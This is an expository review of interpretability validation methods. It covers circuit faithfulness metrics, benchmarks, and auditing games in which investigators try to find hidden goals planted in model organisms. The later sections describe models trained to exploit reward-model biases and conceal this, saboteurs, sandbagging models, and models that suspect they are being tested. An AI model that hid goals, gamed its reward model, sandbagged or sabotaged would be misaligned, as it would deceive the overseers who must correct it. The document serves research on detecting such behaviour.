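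### Two paths to the same answer

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Faithfulness means that the circuit can do the task as well as the whole model. A common formula is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the model scores 1.

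Completeness means that the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses. If researchers remove the same components $K$ from the circuit and from the model, both should react alike, so this difference should be small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit:

$$\lvert m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

Minimality means that the circuit $C$ contains no unnecessary components. In one version, removing any single component $e$ should noticeably change the result $m$, so $\lvert m(C) - m(C \setminus e) \rvert$ should be large for every $e$.

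An invented example shows why all three matter. Suppose a model has two paths, A and B. Either path alone gives "Mary" a lead of 4 points, both together give the same lead, and with neither the lead is 0. A researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A.

| Removed | Lead in the whole model | Lead in the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

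Ablating either A or B alone in the whole model changes nothing, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the ablated path does nothing, although the two paths together produce the entire behaviour. The proposed circuit, which contains A but not B, has a faithfulness of 1 and is minimal because it fails without A. Only the completeness test reveals that B is missing, since removing A leaves a lead of 0 in the circuit but 4 in the model. Adding B makes the circuit complete, but it then fails this test of minimality because removing either path alone doesn't break it.

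Denoising would have found both paths, since restoring either one in an altered sentence brings back the full lead. But it can miss components that work only together, because restoring one of them alone has no effect. Removing components does reveal these, since the behaviour fails without either one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore combine the two methods. Testing completeness directly is rarely practical, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to check.

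GPT-2 has a related kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that normally do little performed the same function. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters. They compared what each layer itself adds to the answer's score with how far the score drops when they ablate the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the layer's own contribution, because an ablation also disturbs later layers, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and some perceptron layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. The compensation was usually partial, but it made important layers look less important.

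Whether a backup head belongs in the circuit depends on the purpose. Someone explaining an ordinary answer can leave the head out because it played little part, but anyone trying to disable a dangerous behaviour needs to include it, since the behaviour may return through the backup.

### Six choices and three circuits

In 2024, two groups tested how well published circuits held up. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind any faithfulness score:

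| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, neurons or latents |
| What to ablate | Components, single connections or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average or a value from another prompt |
| Position | Every token, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Destroy the right answer or restore it |
| Target | The circuit or everything outside it |

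Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different combination of methods. They then retested the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), for completing code documentation, and for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The first two were much less faithful than reported when the test matched the circuit's description more closely.

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87 percent for the IOI circuit. They described the circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole heads, which left many connections outside the circuit in place. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the typical score was well over 100 percent. A score above 100 percent is also a failure of faithfulness, because the isolated circuit scores the right name further above the wrong one than the full model does. Other reasonable ways of running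 the test lowered the score, in some cases below zero.

Even the order of averaging affects a circuit's score. Suppose the right name leads by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another in the whole model, and by 2 points on both in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 80 percent, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50 and 200, gives 125. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which hides large differences between prompts. The circuit's score on individual IOI prompts was often far from 100 percent.

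Miller and colleagues also examined tiny models that other researchers had compiled from known programs. In one of them, one connection carries only the position of each token. Setting it to zero breaks the model, so it seems to belong in the circuit. But patching in its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, and by that test it seems not to belong. So even when a model's program is known, the correct circuit depends on whether working out positions is considered part of the task.

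### Strict tests for six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. For independence, the performance of what remains after the circuit is removed should be statistically independent of the full model's performance. For minimality, removing any connection in the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a randomly added one.

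| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Documenting code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Neither circuit from GPT-2, the largest model in the study, passed any of the tests. Both were still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent as large as the whole model. Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of the IOI circuit and half of the circuit for later years with little effect on faithfulness, so both contained connections they didn't need.

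Passing a test is also weaker evidence when there is little data, because a circuit passes if the data don't reveal a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real difference. They also got an absurd result when they used values from altered prompts for knockouts. Knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either GPT-2 circuit alone. This did not happen when they used zeros.

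### A benchmark with fixed choices

Researchers have since tried to make such scores comparable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, the altered prompts and the scoring, and keeps some test data private. It replaces faithfulness at one circuit size with two measures over all sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

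where $C_k$ is a circuit with at most a share $k$ of the model's connections. CPR is high when circuits do the task well, and CMD is close to zero when they behave like the model. The difference matters for IOI because GPT-2 also has heads that lower the score of the right name. Leaving them out makes a circuit better at the task but a worse description of GPT-2.

On indirect object identification (IOI), the best methods reached a circuit-model distance (CMD) of 0.01 to 0.03, against about 0.7 for random circuits. But a low CMD doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right connections. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The method that patches every connection in turn had one of the best scores for IOI in GPT-2, but on the known circuit its AUROC was 0.28, worse than random guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method had too few examples,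 and that the effects of patching single connections may not predict the effect of patching many at once.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition based on the benchmark. Scores improved when teams averaged several methods or dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. One averaging method achieved the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2, at 2.43, meaning its circuits recovered on average more than twice the model's lead. It also achieved a CMD of 0.03. The same circuits can't have produced both scores, since CMD measures the average distance from 1, which is at least 1.43 for circuits with a CPR of 2.43. So even one method, applied to one behaviour in one model, gives different "best" circuits for different purposes. Only three teams entered the circuit part of the competition, so the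 benchmark is not yet a standard across most of the field.

Using a fixed set of prompts also doesn't make the results general. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) includes tests of small circuits on different versions of the IOI sentences. A circuit found on sentences that name the recipient first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences that name the giver first. A circuit found on giver-first sentences scored 0.12 on those and −0.25 on recipient-first sentences. The choice of test sentences affected the score more than the choice of sentences used to find the circuit.

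The benchmark's other part tests claims about the steps of a computation. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Researchers look for the part of an activation that represents the carried digit and replace it with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. This is like replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but with a prediction for every pair in a large dataset. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the best method matched the predictions 65 percent of the time in its best layer, which only partly supports the idea that the model carries a one. SAE latents generally did no better in these tests than the individual numbers in an activation.

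### What Anthropic's interventions can test

Some of Anthropic's checks can't fail, as the team warned, because the team holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. This method, called constrained patching, is meant to avoid counting effects twice. If researchers changed a unit's output at every layer during a normal run, the change at one layer would already alter the next. They therefore calculate the altered perceptron outputs in advance.

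Suppose a diagram shows unit A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the word "Austin". If the researchers suppress A, B's activity falls almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections they used to calculate the arrow from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free". The real test is whether C and the answer also change. An alternative, iterative patching, lets units within the range of layers being intervened on respond to each other, but it calculates those responses with the replacement model, and errors build up.

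Those errors matter because the replacement model can be mechanistically unfaithful, reaching the right activations through different steps from the original model. Even a perfect match on its training data wouldn't rule this out. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in an 18-layer research model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over further layers, the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. The team has good reason to give the most weight to the effect on the original model's answer, because that effect doesn't depend on the replacement being right about the steps in between.

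The strength of the intervention complicates even this check. Setting units to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers usually push them to negative multiples of their normal activity. In one example, the model completes an invented group's name with the acronym "DAG". Reversing the activity of a unit for acronyms with "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect, but doing so at five times the strength had a clear one. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to overcompensate. That is plausible, but a strong push can also have effects that the unit never has in normal use. Pushing random units equally hard, as Anthropic later did with random SAE directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, helps to tell the two explanations apart.

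### Two units for "green"

A preliminary note that Anthropic published in May 2026 shows why readable labels can't replace interventions. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active units that both seemed to stand for green. The units responded to similar texts, promoted similar words and were in similar layers. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

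The two units differ in the later units they connect to. The first connects to units for naming colours, and the second mostly to units for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code of green, suppressing the second unit made the model give the code for blue. An intervention that has no effect on one prompt therefore doesn't show that a unit has no function.

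To see whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking units. In each group, only one unit changed the model's answer when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the units by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right unit first, and random guessing would score 0.5. With the usual information, the texts that activate a unit and the words it promotes, Claude scored 0.446, hardly better than guessing. Adding the later connections improved the score to 0.355. The researchers tested only ten groups and chose them because the units looked alike, so the result may not apply to typical units.

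### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often present a successful test as proof of a causal claim without stating the assumptions it depends on. They want the field to adopt a practice from econometrics, where an economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took it are comparable to those who didn't. Similarly, a researcher who claims to have found a circuit by patching assumes that the circuit includes every relevant path, that patching didn't activate a dormant one, and that the score measures the behaviour in question.

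Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and how they support it. They propose that authors then list their assumptions in the paper, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

The researchers examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so partly. In an audit of 30 papers, two people found the same problem in 19 to 26, depending on how the researchers resolved their disagreements.

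The audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is, as Lin and Liu largely acknowledge. They chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person classified them. The two readers of the 30 papers saw only abstracts and basic details, and often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. An abstract could hardly have shown a dedicated section, though Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers had one. Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads as one of their main surprises and included completeness among their criteria, which contradicts Lin and Liu's claim that they never engaged with the possibility of parallel paths.

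The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. A reader needs to know the assumptions to interpret the redundant paths, the varying faithfulness scores and the effects that constrained patching guarantees.

Lin and Liu discuss the objection that interpretability is engineering and needn't meet the standards of causal science. They reply that their rules apply only to papers that use causal language, and that other authors can describe what they found. This reply works well for tools such as the probes in Gemini, which only have to detect attacks reliably. It works less well for the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although that experiment also had a practical purpose. The rise in misbehaviour is informative only if the steering did little except remove the model's suspicion of being tested, and anyone who uses the result to decide whether the model is safe relies on that assumption.

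## Testing on models whose secret is known

Anthropic had no correct answer to check its steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against. Researchers can get around this problem by training a model to have a hidden behaviour or goal, then testing whether investigators who haven't been told the secret can find it. This test is called an auditing game, and the altered model is called a model organism, a term from biology for species, such as fruit flies, that scientists study in place of others.

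The three research settings come closest to agreeing on this kind of test. Academics get a known answer and a way to compare methods, Anthropic's researchers can explore without naming a property in advance, and Google DeepMind gets a practical task with a clear measure of success. But the known answer covers only what the trainers put in, not the circuits that produce the behaviour, so an investigator can find it without understanding any of those circuits.

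### A model that flatters its grader

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. A chatbot may then learn to aim for high scores from the reward model instead of trying to please the user. In 2025, Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have this goal and keep it secret.

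Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe two stages of training. In the first, the model was trained on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

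The researchers held back the other five as a test. If the model also acts on preferences it has only read about, it has probably learned a general goal and not just 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found this behavior in an open Llama model they trained in a similar way (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

Three of the four human teams in the original game discovered the hidden objective. SAEs helped because investigators could trace active latents to the idea of reward-model bias. Two simple tricks also got the model to mention reward-model biases. When researchers had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 percent of samples mentioned them. When it continued a third-person text about "the assistant", 11.4 percent did. Both tricks almost completely failed in the Llama replication.

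Success in the original game depended heavily on access to the training data, which contained the Oxford documents. Investigators could use semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. The success of semantic search made Marks think interpretability was less necessary for this task.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that replayed the game. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the Oxford documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE was essentially a complicated way to search the training data.

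The Llama replication provides some evidence against this. In an ordinary SAE that had never been trained on the documents, one latent was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or acted on other listed preferences. The same latent was active when the model read about the Oxford study. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether it would have led an investigator to the answer.

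### Turning activations into sentences and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find such a goal without the documents. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, sees the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

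$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(t) \rVert_2^2, \qquad t \sim V(h)$$

where the average runs over many activations and sampled descriptions. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with a piece of text in place of the list of latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

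The formula does not require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This kept the descriptions readable, but it may have taught the verbaliser Claude's assumptions about how models think. The researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

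The summaries alone gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the two networks were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

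They also tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training on all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that NLAs improve with training, but not that these tasks require one.

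### Checking the descriptions by other means

The paper also contains case studies like those in Anthropic's earlier work, and checks each with a different method. For the "rabbit" couplet, the NLA described a plan to end on "rabbit" before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering vector. When steered, the model most often ended the line in "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

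In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in their original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

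In the third case, Opus 4.6 correctly reported a sum as 491, although its calculator had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph also showed the earlier answer outweighing the calculator's. The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

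A fluent description can still be wrong, and NLAs often make false statements about the model's input text. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts a safety team wants to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both points. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

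They recommend trusting general themes more than details. For example, when a text was about Korean historical records, the NLA got the topic right but named a specific historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims that recur over several tokens are more often true. Removing true claims from a description also harms reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. False claims didn't become rarer as training improved reconstruction.

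These checks cover claims about the input text, which anyone can read, so they don't show how often the NLA is wrong about what a model suspects or intends. To check its readings of whether a model suspects a test, the researchers changed conditions that should make that suspicion stronger or weaker. The NLA detected more suspicion in evaluations than in real use. It also detected more when they steered the model towards the idea of a test, and less when they steered it away. More realistic prompts tended to reduce the suspicion it detected. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5 percent of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to suspicion, but a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

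### The same audit without the documents

For the hidden-objective game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a new SAE on general data that did not include the Oxford documents. They gave different combinations of tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not only that the model had a habit involving chocolate.

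| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable benefit | Agents sometimes found the cause |
| First-stage data only | No reliable benefit | No benefit, because search already did well |
| All training data | No reliable benefit | More wins |

In the second condition, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did worse when they had all the data, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and looked mainly there. An NLA was therefore most useful when the agent couldn't search or searched in the wrong place. It helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

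Noqta's summary of the work gives success rates of 12 to 15 percent with NLAs and under 3 percent for the baselines. By these figures, most audits failed even with NLAs. If runs were independent, ten NLA runs would have a 72 to 80 percent chance of producing at least one correct report, but someone would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

The test was also less blind for the tools' builders than for the agents. The builders trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents. That is a fair way to audit a real model, but it means that information from the documents was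 already in the NLA's weights.

### How the planting method affects the result

A planted behaviour can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a word secret, and investigators can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. A natural behaviour may not involve such a concept.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the planting method matters. The researchers gave each of 56 versions of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained some versions on documents about the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using either good examples only or both good and bad ones. An AI agent investigated each model with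 an ordinary chat interface and, in most conditions, one extra tool.

The table shows how much the five tools that read or change activations raised or lowered the agent's success rate, on average:

| Planting method | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples | +6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Good examples | Almost none |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
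| Demonstrations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

A team that tested only the first kind of model would have concluded that interpretability helps. Overall, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with chat alone and 58.0 percent, its best result, when another model wrote many text openings for the target to continue. This technique needs no access to activations, but it also benefits from how the secret was planted. It worked mainly on models that had learned the secret from documents, and these may repeat their training material when asked to continue a document.

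SAEs did help with some behaviours. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two text-based tools reached 15. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also reported mixed results. Making the model continue from a chosen opening worked best in two of the three settings. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates an activation directly into likely next words, worked best in the third.

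To control for differences in the strength of planted behaviours, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to show the same quirk about equally often. The quirks were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. Some versions were still much easier to interpret than others, and those that acquired the quirk as part of the model's normal later training were often among the hardest.

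They also trained new models on answers from models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models but only 16.3 percent in the new ones. These models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, so the drop may differ in size for a large model with a dangerous goal.

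Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens revealed more about a quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So researchers can't correct for unrealistic planting just by assuming that every score is too high.

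A model may not have the secret behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. Each model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be a flaw in the model rather than in the investigator's method.

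How well NLAs work probably depends on the planting method too. In a small test, *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, one way of using NLA descriptions identified 40 percent of behaviours in models with no training against confession, 31 percent in models trained against it with good examples, and none in models trained with both good and bad examples. The test had only five runs per model, and no agent could choose where to apply the NLA, so the results are weak evidence of the best an NLA could do.

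### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose on its own. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code, answering that a function called with 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9 when the range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1.

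An AI investigator found thousands of such behaviours in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI agent to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. This agent always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, access to them changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings tried, which is indistinguishable from zero.

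The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA description included the causal link only 0.6 percent of the time. In a model with a planted goal, an unexpected mention of reward models is a strong clue. By contrast, finding "max" and "min" in the activations in the coding example adds little, because both are already in the prompt.

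The result is more convincing because Kantamneni and Marks worked on both this study and the NLA paper. However, the study didn't test steering or patching, because the agent could read activations but not change them. It also covered only behaviours whose causes people can find by editing a prompt. Anthropic uses NLAs for questions such as whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and editing a prompt may not reveal that.

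Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs had contributed to the original case studies. They described four of the behaviours to older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Someone who knew the answer had written the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if a model can guess that mistranslated training data made Claude answer in Russian, the NLA at most helped pick out that guess from the others.

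### What each setting would still ask for

By academic standards, an auditing game needs some models without a planted goal, because an investigator who suspects every model will flag every model that has one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included this control. A person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

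It is hard to get reliable statistics from auditing games with human investigators, because people can't play again once they know the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team investigate ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Because the team couldn't replay the game, the researchers decline to give detection rates. SAEs and some other methods looked promising only in later analysis, when the researchers already knew the answers.

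Anthropic's case-study standard would require more evidence about the mechanism. An NLA's output can indicate that the altered Haiku connects chocolate with reward-model bias, but not how this connection leads the model to add chocolate to a recipe. Researchers could suppress the representation of reward-model bias while the model writes a recipe. If the chocolate disappeared and the recipe otherwise stayed sensible, that would be evidence that the model was acting on the goal while writing the recipe. If the chocolate remained, the habit might have become independent of the goal the trainers intended.

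Google DeepMind would want to know whether a method that takes less compute would also work. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each activation needs about 500 tokens of description, so nobody can run it on everything a model writes. An alternative for detecting suspicion is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a deceptive model might lie, and that an honest one might work out that it was in a test only when asked. Both objections are plausible, and researchers could test the first on models trained to suspect a test and deny having done so.
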